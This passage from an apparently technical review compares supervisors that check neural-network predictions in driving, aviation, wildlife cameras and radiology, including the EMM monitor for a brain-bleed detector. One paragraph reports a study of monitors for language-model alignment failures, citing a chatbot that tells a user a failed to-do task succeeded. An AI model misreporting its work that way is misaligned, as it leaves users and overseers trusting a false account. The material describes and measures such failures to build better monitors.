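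These measures also depend on whether the evaluation covers single predictions or the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The supervisor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or detected objects appeared suddenly. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors on single frames, with an availability cost of only 0.065. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced the car's running time by 80%. A single alarm ended the run, so even rare false alarms stopped the car early in most runs.

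In a test of a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, the supervisor removed 80% of the hazard when each candidate place was judged separately, but only about a third when the judgment was based on where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good landing place can be dangerous, because the drone may then have to open its parachute wherever it is.

### Does it help to look inside the network?

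*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that checking inputs and outputs is not enough. A picture can look normal and produce a confident output even when the internal features the network usually relies on are missing. The paper calls such a picture "out of model scope", a term Dario and colleagues define differently. It also notes that guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists a network's internal representation of the situation as a separate target for monitoring.

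*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether a network's internal ("latent") values improve a supervisor that already has simpler signals. It uses two driving networks: LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car from its cameras, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds. For LaneSegNet, the simpler signals were properties of the predicted lanes. For VAD, they were the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table shows the AUROC for several definitions of failure.

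| Network and definition of failure | Internal values | Simple signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: matched lanes are off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path is more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path ends more than 1 m to the side of the driver's | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final direction differs by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
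| VAD: path passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary where the driver's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The simple signals did at least as well as the internal values under every definition, and adding internal values to them never gave a statistically clear improvement. One supervisor measured only how unusual VAD's internal image features were. It did no better than chance (0.50 to 0.53), although the same approach had some success with LaneSegNet (up to 0.73).

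A supervisor's scores depended heavily on how failure was defined. The first three definitions for VAD compare the planned path with the human driver's, which favors the simple signals because they include the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two definitions, which depend on other road users and road boundaries that the simple signals don't contain. Scores were lower on these two, especially for close passes.

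The high scores for direction errors are also misleading. These errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a supervisor that used only the driving command scored 0.795. On sharp bends, where most direction errors occur, every supervisor was close to chance. The supervisors had mostly learned to recognise turns, so a car that used one would reject many correctly planned turns.

The result also depends on which simple signals the internal values are compared with. When a failure meant either a path more than 2 m off or a new collision, the internal values scored 0.844. That was higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815), but lower than the motion, command and planned path together (0.900). Testing only one of the weaker combinations would have made internal access look worthwhile.

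By this last definition, 31% of VAD's plans failed. When the supervisors accepted 80% of the plans, the failure rate among accepted plans fell to 20% with internal values, 17% with simple signals and just under 18% with both. Many of these failures may have been harmless, since a plan can end up far from the human driver's by going faster or slower along the same route.

The audit covers only two networks and fairly simple supervisors, and it used recorded drives, so a bad plan could not cause an accident. Other internal features might still be useful, including those in the landing study. To find out, developers can build the best supervisor they can from simple signals, then add the internal features and compare the two versions on the same inputs.

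## How can agreement and supervisor alarms be combined?

A system with both an ensemble and a supervisor can check each prediction by whether the ensemble's members agree and whether the supervisor raises an alarm. Suppose such a system makes 10,000 predictions, 500 of them wrong. The agreement check misses 40% of these errors, because the members give the same wrong answer, and the supervisor misses 30%. There are also false alarms, as the members disagree on 4% of the correct predictions and the supervisor rejects 5%.

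The table shows the four possible cases. It assumes that the two checks are independent, so when one misses an error or raises a false alarm, the other is no more likely than usual to do the same.

| Members | Supervisor | Predictions | Share wrong | What this suggests | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Accepts | 8,724 | 0.7% | A correct prediction, or an error that both checks miss | Use the prediction |
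| Agree | Alarms | 596 | 23% | An unusual but easy input, or a gap that all members share | Take another reading and act cautiously until then |
| Disagree | Accepts | 451 | 20% | An ordinary-looking input that is ambiguous or hard | Wait for a clearer view, or ask a stronger model or a person |
| Disagree | Alarms | 229 | 92% | An input that the models can't handle | Use the full fallback and keep the input for later training |

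When only one check rejects a prediction, the prediction is usually still correct (817 of 1,047 cases), so stopping the car each time would be a poor response, and a milder one is often enough. If the members agree on a speed limit of 70 but the supervisor raises an alarm, the car can stay at its current lower speed until the next frame. If the members are split between 20 and 70, it can drive at 20 until it is closer to the sign.

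The type of supervisor determines which errors fall in each row. Weiss and Tonella (2023) summarise their earlier comparisons in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*. Supervisors that measure how unusual a network's internal activity is tend to detect corrupted and invalid inputs but miss ambiguous inputs that resemble the training data. Supervisors based on the network's top score can in principle detect all three kinds of input, but an attacker can alter an image so that a wrong answer gets a high score.

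The ensemble members all voted the same way on the muddy sign discussed earlier. A supervisor that checks only for unusual inputs could miss that sign too, because muddy signs are common enough to be in the training data. When an agreement check is paired with a supervisor, at least one of the two should therefore use the size of the output scores.

### Rejecting on either signal or only on both

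The strictest rule rejects a prediction if the members disagree or the supervisor raises an alarm. An error gets through only if both checks miss it. If the checks are independent, this happens to 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of errors, or 60. The system also accepts 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2% of the correct predictions, or 8,664, so its residual error is 60 in 8,724, or 0.7%.

The result is much worse if agreement also misses every error that the supervisor misses. The table compares the two situations, with independent false alarms in both.

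| Rule | False alarms | Errors accepted if independent | Residual error | Errors accepted if misses overlap fully | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 380 | 200 | 2.1% | 200 | 2.1% |
| Supervisor alone | 475 | 150 | 1.6% | 150 | 1.6% |
| Reject on either signal | 836 | 60 | 0.7% | 150 | 1.7% |
| Reject only on both | 19 | 290 | 3.0% | 200 | 2.1% |

With full overlap, adding the agreement check to the supervisor rejects another 361 correct predictions but no additional errors. The residual error rises from 1.6% to 1.7%, and the acceptance rate falls from 92% to 88%.

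An extra check lowers the residual error only if it rejects a larger share of the remaining errors than of the remaining correct predictions. Here, agreement rejects 4% of the correct predictions that the supervisor accepts, so it must also reject more than 4% of the 150 errors that the supervisor misses, which means at least seven. Between the two extremes, the formula for error correlation also works for misses. At a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss the same 94 errors, and the residual error is 1.1%.

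Even a clear improvement may not justify the ensemble, because a stricter supervisor threshold might remove as many errors at the same acceptance rate.

Rejecting a prediction only when both checks raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through every error that either check misses. This rule works best if both checks catch the same errors but raise false alarms on different inputs. If they catch exactly the same errors, it accepts the same 200 errors as agreement alone, but with 19 false alarms instead of 380.

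*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states the same principle and illustrates it with two supervisors for a language model. One used the model's internal features, and its false-alarm rate roughly doubled with each distribution shift. The other was a hand-written sentence parser with no false alarms. Requiring both alarms gave no false alarms and still caught every target case. But each supervisor must have caught every target case on its own, so the parser alone would have done just as well.

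There is better evidence for rejecting an output when either check flags it if the two checks look for different problems. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier for unsafe conversations with detectors for unfamiliar ones. In one example, a chatbot fails to add a task to a to-do list but tells the user that it succeeded. The classifier accepted the conversation because its training data contained only successful attempts, all labelled safe. The detector flagged it because the error message was unfamiliar.

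The combination caught an average of 45% of failures across seven kinds that Feng and colleagues had kept out of the training data, compared with 39% for the classifier alone. A classifier with 20 times as many parameters gave a smaller gain. They set the false-alarm rate on familiar, safe conversations, but in use the detector would also flag harmless but unusual ones. They suggest adding these to the training data over time.

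### Three supervisors for one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested every combination of their three supervisors, which check the aircraft's position and attitude (ODD), the properties of the picture (OOD) and the network's internal values (OMS). The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, and the pictures were synthetic views of runways from Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept the 64% of the 12,212 available training pictures that met the geometric limits. They trained the network on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and used 1,458 pictures of five other runways for validation.

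The 2,212 test pictures showed another 79 runways. A picture counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped it too little (an intersection over union below 0.7). This threshold is stricter than the usual 0.5, which partly explains why the network was wrong on 20% of the pictures.

The researchers connected the supervisors in series, and any of them could reject a picture. The table adds the results for these combinations to the earlier results for ordinary test pictures. Acceptance rates and residual errors are again calculated from the three measures.

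| Supervisors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Acceptance rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% |
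| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 72.7% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the supervisors complement each other, because the safety gain of a combination is close to the sum of the separate gains. The residual hazard measured with all three supervisors supports this conclusion. It was 0.105, close to the value of about 0.100 expected if the supervisors missed errors independently.

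Yet the system accepted only 59% of the pictures, and 17.7% of those were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any supervisor. The supervisors' independence did not help much because the ODD and OOD supervisors reject correct predictions almost as often as wrong ones. Adding the OOD supervisor to the other two lowered the acceptance rate by 13 percentage points without lowering the error rate among accepted pictures.

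The OOD supervisor is more useful when pictures are badly degraded. The researchers added five kinds of corruption to the test pictures, including fog and noise, each at three levels. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures. The OMS supervisor accepted most of them, and 89% of the predictions it accepted were wrong, so relying on it was worse than having no supervisor. The OOD supervisor rejected every picture. But neither supervisor worked well with a medium level of a frosted-glass effect. The two together left a residual error of 41%, compared with the network's own error rate of 39%.

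Dario and colleagues recommend checking ODD first, then OOD and finally OMS. The first two checks let the system reject an input before it runs the network. The OMS check comes last because corruption can disturb the network's internal values as well as its prediction. They therefore want the OOD supervisor to remove clearly abnormal pictures before the OMS supervisor makes finer distinctions among the rest.

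This system accepts the same predictions whatever the order of the checks, since each prediction has to pass all three. The order does affect how much computing the system does and which reason it records for a rejection. It could also affect which predictions the system accepts if the developers tuned the OMS supervisor only on pictures that had passed the other two checks. The researchers judge that current supervisors reject too many correct predictions to be used in safety-critical systems.

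### Asking a larger model when the first is unsure

In a different kind of sequence, a prediction that passes the first check skips the others. BiSupervised, the system that Weiss and Tonella proposed in 2023, runs a small model on a local device and a large one on a remote server:

1. The small model makes a prediction. If its confidence is above a threshold, the system uses the prediction.
2. Otherwise, the system sends the input to the large model. If that model's confidence is above a second threshold, the system uses its prediction.
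3. If neither model is confident enough, the system uses its fallback.

Their example is a wildlife camera. When there is no animal in the picture, the small model confidently recognises this and the camera doesn't need the server. In fog, the small model predicts a beaver with low confidence, and the large model recognises a deer. If mud covers the lens, neither model is confident, and the camera sends the park's staff a warning.

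The main purpose was to save money and time. On photographs of 1,000 categories, the small model was right 68% of the time and the large one 85%. The system could keep about 40% of the photographs on the local device and still be almost as accurate as the large model alone. On answerable questions about Wikipedia passages, the combination gave the exact answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the large model. The combination can be more accurate than the large model if the small model is right on some inputs that the large one gets wrong, and the first supervisor identifies those inputs.

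The table compares the full system with the small model and a single supervisor. Weiss and Tonella tuned both for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The large models include two versions of GPT-3, so the accuracies are dated.

| Task | Small model: acceptance rate | Small model: residual error | Both models: acceptance rate | Both models: residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 86% | 17% | 87% | 6% |
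| Sorting software issues | 84% | 23% | 85% | 12% |
| Classifying photographs | 77% | 21% | 85% | 10% |
| Answering questions | 81% | 30% | 87% | 25% |
| The same, with unanswerable questions added | 65% | 61% | 84% | 66% |

On the first four tasks, the full system accepted more inputs and made fewer errors on them. Much of this improvement comes from using a better model. A large model with its own supervisor would have been a more informative comparison for a safety-critical system, but the paper's table does not include one.

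The last row shows the weakness of accepting predictions early. Weiss and Tonella think that the small model confidently answered some unanswerable questions, so they never reached the second supervisor. Making the second threshold stricter removed only answers from the large model, including correct ones. If the first stage accepts 20 wrong predictions in 1,000, those 20 errors remain even if the second stage is perfect. The first threshold therefore has to be strict enough to meet the safety target by itself, even if this sends more inputs to the large model.

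They also suggest sending only inputs with high epistemic uncertainty to a larger model, since it may have learned to handle fog but can't recover what mud hides. Disagreement between ensemble members could help distinguish the two cases, but only roughly. The system could then go straight to its fallback for inputs obscured by mud.

### Learning how much weight each signal deserves

A system can also merge the signals into one score, such as the odds that a prediction is correct. In the example of 10,000 predictions, these odds are 9,500 to 500, or 19 to 1, before any check. Agreement is 0.96/0.40 = 2.4 times as likely for a correct prediction as for a wrong one, and the supervisor is 0.95/0.30 ≈ 3.2 times as likely to accept a correct prediction as a wrong one. If the checks are independent, the odds after both are 19 × 2.4 × 3.2, or about 144 to 1, which gives the same residual error of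 0.7% as before.

If the misses overlap fully, this calculation counts the same evidence twice. The true odds are then about 58 to 1, slightly lower than the 60 to 1 for the supervisor's acceptance alone. A learned score can account for such overlaps because it is fitted to examples that include all the signals together.

For example, SPROUT calculates nine kinds of uncertainty measure for each prediction (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023, *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*). Some, such as the highest score and the entropy of the scores, use only the classifier's output. Others compare the input with the training data or check whether other classifiers agree. A *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these measures to decide whether to block the prediction. SPROUT needs no access to the classifier's internal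 workings.

To train the forest, the researchers ran eight types of classifier on 29 data sets, most of them tables of numbers such as network traffic records. This produced more than 13 million predictions, each labeled right or wrong. They then tested the forest on four other data sets. Some classifiers were wrong on up to 40% of inputs without SPROUT, but the residual hazard was always below 10% with it.

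In the best case, a simple classifier of network traffic was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT blocked 22.64% of inputs, including every error, so nearly all the predictions it blocked were wrong. SPROUT did worse with a decision tree on another set of network data. The tree was right on 85.2% of inputs, and SPROUT caught half of the tree's errors but also blocked correct predictions on 5% of all inputs. These figures imply that the system accepted about 88% of predictions, of which 8.4% were wrong.

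Measures of agreement with or among other classifiers accounted for 87% of the total importance in the forest, compared with about 6% for the classifier's top score and entropy together and 2% for an autoencoder's reconstruction error. These percentages don't show how the forest would perform without a given measure, because when several measures carry similar information, a forest can rely on one and give little weight to the others.

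Some of the classifiers that SPROUT used as checks were probably much better than the simple ones they checked. If so, the system could use the better classifier's prediction directly. Zoppi and colleagues did not test deep networks designed for images, for which a much stronger check may be hard to find. Their method also takes a lot of computing time because it runs many extra classifiers on every input.

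### Merging probabilities

If both checks output the probability that a prediction is correct, multiplying the two probabilities is wrong. In the example, a prediction has a 97.9% chance of being correct if the members agree and a 98.4% chance if the supervisor accepts it. Two independent signs of correctness should raise the probability, here to 99.3%, but multiplying gives 96.3%.

Multiplying probabilities makes sense when they refer to separate conditions that must all hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called CoCo for this situation. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a system with a neural network will stay safe, but only under certain assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise. In CoCo, a separate supervisor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and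 a formula combines the estimates.

Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, which hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The product is 0.09, while the average is 0.5, which is far too high because the second assumption very likely fails. The product is exactly the probability that both hold only if the assumptions are independent. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72, but the true probability can be anywhere from 0.7 (if the assumptions never fail together) to 0.8 (if the first fails only when the second does).

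Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the product can be from the truth. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the largest errors in the two supervisors' probabilities, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the variances of their outputs. Under several conditions, including independence of the assumptions once the merged probability is known, the product's average error is at most the larger of 4*e*₁*e*₂ and

√(*V*₁*V*₂) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂

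With errors of up to 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this limit is 0.14. The corresponding limit for a weighted average is always at least 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

They tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was a car with a weak engine that had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The proof for the car assumed a suitable starting position and noise level (the state assumption) and a hill of the expected steepness (the model assumption). The other was an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. It had to stay 10 to 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In about a third of its runs, a fin got stuck, which violated the model assumption.

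The table shows how well each method predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe or, for the car, reach the top in time. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, so lower is better.

| Method | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State supervisor alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
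| Model supervisor alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian method | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

Every method of combining the two supervisors was better than either supervisor alone at separating safe runs from unsafe ones. Multiplying their outputs requires no data on how the two behave together, so separate teams can develop the supervisors. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method need such data. They did better than multiplication on some measures, but neither was best on every measure.

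A system that acts only on high probabilities needs good calibration at those probabilities, not just on average. In the car test, the product overestimated the chance of success by up to 0.18 in some ranges of its output. The researchers recalibrated the supervisors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence, but the largest overestimate hardly changed. One supervisor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%. The researchers suggest using the merged probability as an early warning, not as the final decision.

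### Voting among supervisors

Developers can also build an ensemble of supervisors. Suppose three independent supervisors each miss 30% of errors and reject 5% of correct predictions. If any one of them can reject a prediction, together they miss 2.7% of errors but reject 14% of correct predictions. If at least two must raise an alarm to reject a prediction, they miss 21.6% of errors and reject 0.7% of correct predictions, so a majority vote improves on a single supervisor in both respects. For the 10,000 predictions, it would lower the residual error from 1.6% to 1.1% and raise the acceptance rate from 92% to 95%.

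Like other models, real supervisors share mistakes. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) tested this with *safety filters*, supervisors that check a driving command and replace it if it seems dangerous. The study used 57,000 frames from simulated drives, recorded by six cameras on the car, and treated commands in the five frames before a collision as unsafe. The filters differed in their training method and pre-trained vision model.

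| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| One filter (average of five of the same type) | 75.7% | 71.1% |
| Majority vote of those five filters | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| Majority vote of 30 filters of six types | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| One larger filter with more layers (average) | 88.8% | 50.5% |
| Two filters, with the 30 deciding if they disagree | 77.6% | 75.8% |

Voting among five filters of the same type raised both figures by about two percentage points. The mixed ensemble caught a share of unsafe commands ten points higher than a single filter did, and it accepted about as many safe ones. It still missed 19% of unsafe commands and rejected 23% of safe ones, and these error rates are far too high for a car.

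The arrangement in the last row needs less computing than the full vote, since the two filters disagreed on only 22% of commands. But it caught fewer unsafe commands, because the 30 filters did not vote when the two were both wrong. In a related approach, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a learned supervisor that considers context when monitoring an ensemble of AI controllers.

Tabbara and Sibai also trained filters in four simulated towns and tested them in three others. In the new towns, majority voting still made fewer errors than the average filter, but the improvement was smaller. For one training method, the reduction in errors at recognising dangerous situations fell from 19% to 10%, and for another from 12% to 5%. Accidents in the new towns were similar to those in the old ones, so this was a mild test of how well an ensemble of supervisors copes with unfamiliar conditions.

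## Can a separate ensemble check a model it cannot see inside?

A hospital that buys a program to find bleeding in the brain usually receives only the program's answers. The vendor keeps the weights and training data private, which rules out Monte Carlo dropout, limits on internal values and many of the other checks described so far. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that many of these run with little monitoring.

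The buyer can still train its own networks to do the same task. These networks process every scan alongside the purchased model, and the supervisor uses the number that agree with the purchased model as its signal. The purchased model remains the primary model, and the system never replaces its answer with theirs. A carmaker could check a purchased steering system in the same way.

If the vendor also supplies probabilities, the comparison can be finer. *Ensuring Real Time Reliability* (2024) describes a test with three commercial chest X-ray models, which measures how far a primary model's probabilities are from those of two supplementary models. One of its measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for each answer. Suppose one model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The divergence is 0.33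 bits, but a count of yes/no answers would record agreement because both probabilities are above 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the count would record disagreement, although the divergence is only 0.03 bits.

### Five networks and a bleeding detector

Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested such a supervisor, the *Ensembled Monitoring Model* (EMM), at Stanford University (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025). The main model they checked was an FDA-cleared commercial product that reports whether a head CT scan shows bleeding inside the skull. They also tested EMM on an open-source detector that had come second in a 2019 competition.

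EMM consists of five convolutional networks from two families, ResNet and DenseNet. The researchers trained all five on the 18,370 public scans from the 2019 competition, about 41% of which show bleeding. They tested on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which show bleeding. To check the open-source detector, they retrained it on half of the competition scans and trained EMM on the other half, so the two shared no training scans. They could not do this for the commercial product because its training data is secret. The competition's licence forbids commercial use, but the researchers could not find out whether the vendor had used the scans.

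The table shows the results for the FDA-cleared model.

| EMM's five networks | Cleared model right | Cleared model wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 | 34.9% |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 | 20.3% |

A system that accepted only answers with full agreement would use 55% of all answers and reduce the error rate among those it accepted from 20.3% to 8.5%. It would still accept 138 of the 592 errors, or 23%. Fang and colleagues describe these hidden errors as about 4% of all scans. That is correct, but it understates the risk for a doctor who relies on full agreement, because one in twelve of the 1,617 answers with full agreement is wrong.

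### What the hidden errors looked like

Of the 138 hidden errors, 117 were missed bleeds and 21 were false reports of bleeding. Across all scans, the cleared model also missed bleeds much more often than it falsely reported them. It found 783 of the 1,315 bleeds, or 60%, and wrongly reported bleeding in 60 of the 1,604 other scans. When all five networks agreed that there was bleeding, 3.2% of the answers were wrong, compared with 12.1% when all agreed that there was none. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports that EMM shows the doctor a red, yellow or green confidence level. Given these error rates, a green light on a "no bleeding" answer deserves less trust than one on a "bleeding" answer.

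When the researchers looked at the scans with hidden errors, they found mostly very faint bleeds and features that resemble blood. Calcium deposits and some tumours, for example, look dense on a CT scan, as fresh blood does. To find out what produces full agreement, they also annotated 281 scans in detail and used Shapley analysis, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a result. The volume of blood mattered most for scans with bleeding, while brain size, the patient's age and head rotation were the main factors for the others.

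In scans with bleeding, agreement largely reflects how easy the bleed is to see. Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs predicts this pattern, which is strong here. Of the bleeds that the cleared model found, 81% were also found by all five networks. If the networks erred independently, each would have to find about 96% of bleeds to match that figure, and all five would miss the same bleed only about once in eight million. Yet of the bleeds that the cleared model missed, 22% were also missed by all five. According to Fang and colleagues' 2026 policy brief, radiologists also find such scans difficult, so the human fallback is probably least reliable on them too.

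The cleared model's errors may also have been unusually easy to detect because it made so many. It found 60% of bleeds in the Stanford test, while *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a review that pooled 51 studies, reports an average of 94.5%. A better primary model would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them might go undetected in cases of full agreement, since the obvious ones would be gone.

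### Most disagreements do not cause an alert

EMM's alarms depend on thresholds for the level of agreement, so a network can disagree without triggering an alarm. Fang and colleagues set these thresholds with the help of radiologists, based on how accurate the cleared model was at each level.

| Cleared model's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence (alert) |
|---|---|---|---|
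| Bleeding | 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleeding | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

After an alert, the radiologist is meant to set the model's answer aside and read the scan in the usual way. The published percentages imply that alerts covered about 19 of the 60 false reports of bleeding and about 100 of the 532 missed bleeds, or only a fifth of all errors. In about 335 other cases, at least one network disagreed with the model's wrong answer, but the system showed "similar confidence", which gives the radiologist no reason to be more careful than usual. The same thresholds produced about 64 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, because the cleared model was right in more than 60% of the scans with any disagreement.

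When the cleared model reported no bleeding and all five networks contradicted it, the networks were right in about 100 of 125 cases. As with Zoppi and colleagues' SPROUT, the checking networks may be better than the model they check. A fair test of EMM would compare the cleared model and five networks together with the five networks alone, leaving the radiologist the same number of scans to read unaided in each case.

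### How common bleeding is changes what agreement means

How often a unanimous answer is wrong depends on *prevalence*, the share of scans that show bleeding, even if the networks behave the same way on each type of scan. In the test, the cleared model and all five networks reported bleeding in 48% of the scans with bleeding and 1.3% of those without. A unanimous report of bleeding is therefore about 37 times as likely for a scan with bleeding as for one without. If half of all scans show bleeding, the odds that the report is right are 37 to 1. If only 5% do, the odds of bleeding start at 1 to 19 and the unanimous report raises them to 37 to 19, or about 2 to 1, so about a third of such reports would be wrong.

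The table applies this calculation to both answers. It assumes that bleeds are equally hard to see at every prevalence.

| Prevalence | All "bleeding" answers: share wrong | With full agreement | All "no bleeding" answers: share wrong | With full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (test set) | 7.1% | 3.2% | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 15.3% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 26.3% | 13.4% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
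| 5% | 54.4% | 34.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Full agreement cuts the share of wrong answers in every row, but a hospital that relied on the test set's figure of 8.5% would be misled. Where bleeding is rare, a prediction of "no bleeding" is nearly always right, and the networks add little. A prediction of "bleeding" there is wrong more often than not, and full agreement makes it only moderately reliable.

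Fang and colleagues studied the effect of alerts at prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5% by resampling the test scans. They assumed that the radiologist corrects every error that causes an alert, then compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms. For "bleeding" answers, the gains were 4.7%, 11% and 38%, and the false-alarm rates were 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. For "no bleeding" answers, the gains were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, and the false-alarm rates were 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%.

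These percentages are hard to compare because the gains are relative to the accuracy of one type of answer, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. Converting both to numbers per 1,000 scans makes them easier to compare.

| Prevalence | False reports of bleeding corrected | False alarms on "bleeding" answers | Missed bleeds corrected | False alarms on "no bleeding" answers |
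|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

As bleeding becomes rarer, alerts on "bleeding" answers become more useful and alerts on "no bleeding" answers become less useful. Fang and colleagues conclude that "bleeding" alerts are worthwhile at every prevalence, but "no bleeding" alerts only at 30%. By these counts, however, the benefits and drawbacks of "bleeding" alerts at 30% prevalence are closer to equal.

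The paper's conclusion about "no bleeding" answers gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed bleed. At a prevalence of 5%, the radiologist reviews 14 correct answers to find four missed bleeds. A missed bleed can be fatal, and each extra review takes a few minutes, so a hospital could reasonably accept this. However, frequent false alarms may lead radiologists to ignore the alerts altogether.

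The prevalence in each department also matters. In 8,935 recent scans at the researchers' own institution, bleeding appeared in 34.8% of scans of in-patients, 9.1% of out-patients and only 6.5% of emergency patients, although *Stanford Medicine's New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* associates the highest prevalence with emergency departments. For an emergency department like this one, the 5% row is the most relevant, and alerts about missed bleeds have the worst balance in that row.

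### How many networks, and how much data?

Fang and colleagues tested EMM with one to five networks. They scored each version by combining, across all thresholds, the share of the primary model's errors that EMM detects with the share of its alarms that are justified. For the cleared model, this score rose up to four networks and then levelled off. A matching score for recognising correct answers kept improving up to five. They recommend starting with four or five networks. All of these networks learned from the same scans, so the result does not show how much a network trained on different data would add.

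More training scans also helped, but the original study found little further gain after about 10,000. The policy brief puts that point at roughly a quarter of the full set, or about 4,600 scans. Large networks trained on only 918 scans generally did worst, but when the prevalence of bleeding was 5%, small networks trained on those 918 scans did best. The researchers suggest that large networks trained on the full set had adapted too closely to its prevalence of 41%. A hospital where bleeding is rare therefore can't assume that the largest ensemble is the best supervisor.

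Every new task needs its own labelled scans, and producing them is a considerable expense for a hospital that bought a finished product partly to avoid such work. Fang and colleagues expect language models to reduce this expense by extracting labels from existing radiology reports. They also found that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training scans did not represent all groups equally well. An average error rate under full agreement may therefore underestimate the risk of error for some patients.

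The same Stanford laboratory has developed a supervisor that doesn't need predictions from other networks. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes how the supervisor converts each scan into a list of numbers and measures its distance from earlier scans in which a vendor's detector had correctly found no bleeding. If a new scan is far from these, a "no bleeding" answer is suspect. In the test, the detector alone found 64% of bleeds. Adding the supervisor raised this to 75% or 81%, depending on the threshold, with moderately more false positives. The method doesn't rely on different networks making different mistakes, but a scan with a very faint bleed may still look much like a normal one.

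### Arguing Machines

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) had tried the same design on a car several years earlier, in *Arguing Machines*. They paired a closed primary system with a second network and, when the two disagreed, asked a person to decide.

The first test used 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, with ResNet-50 as the primary model and an older network, VGG-16, as the check. ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2% of the photographs, and the two networks gave different labels for 23.3% of them. If a person labeled all the photographs in that 23.3% correctly, the error rate would fall to 10.7%. If the person instead labeled the same number of photographs chosen at random, it would fall only to 19.3%. Merging the two networks' predictions without a person gave an error rate of 24.4%.

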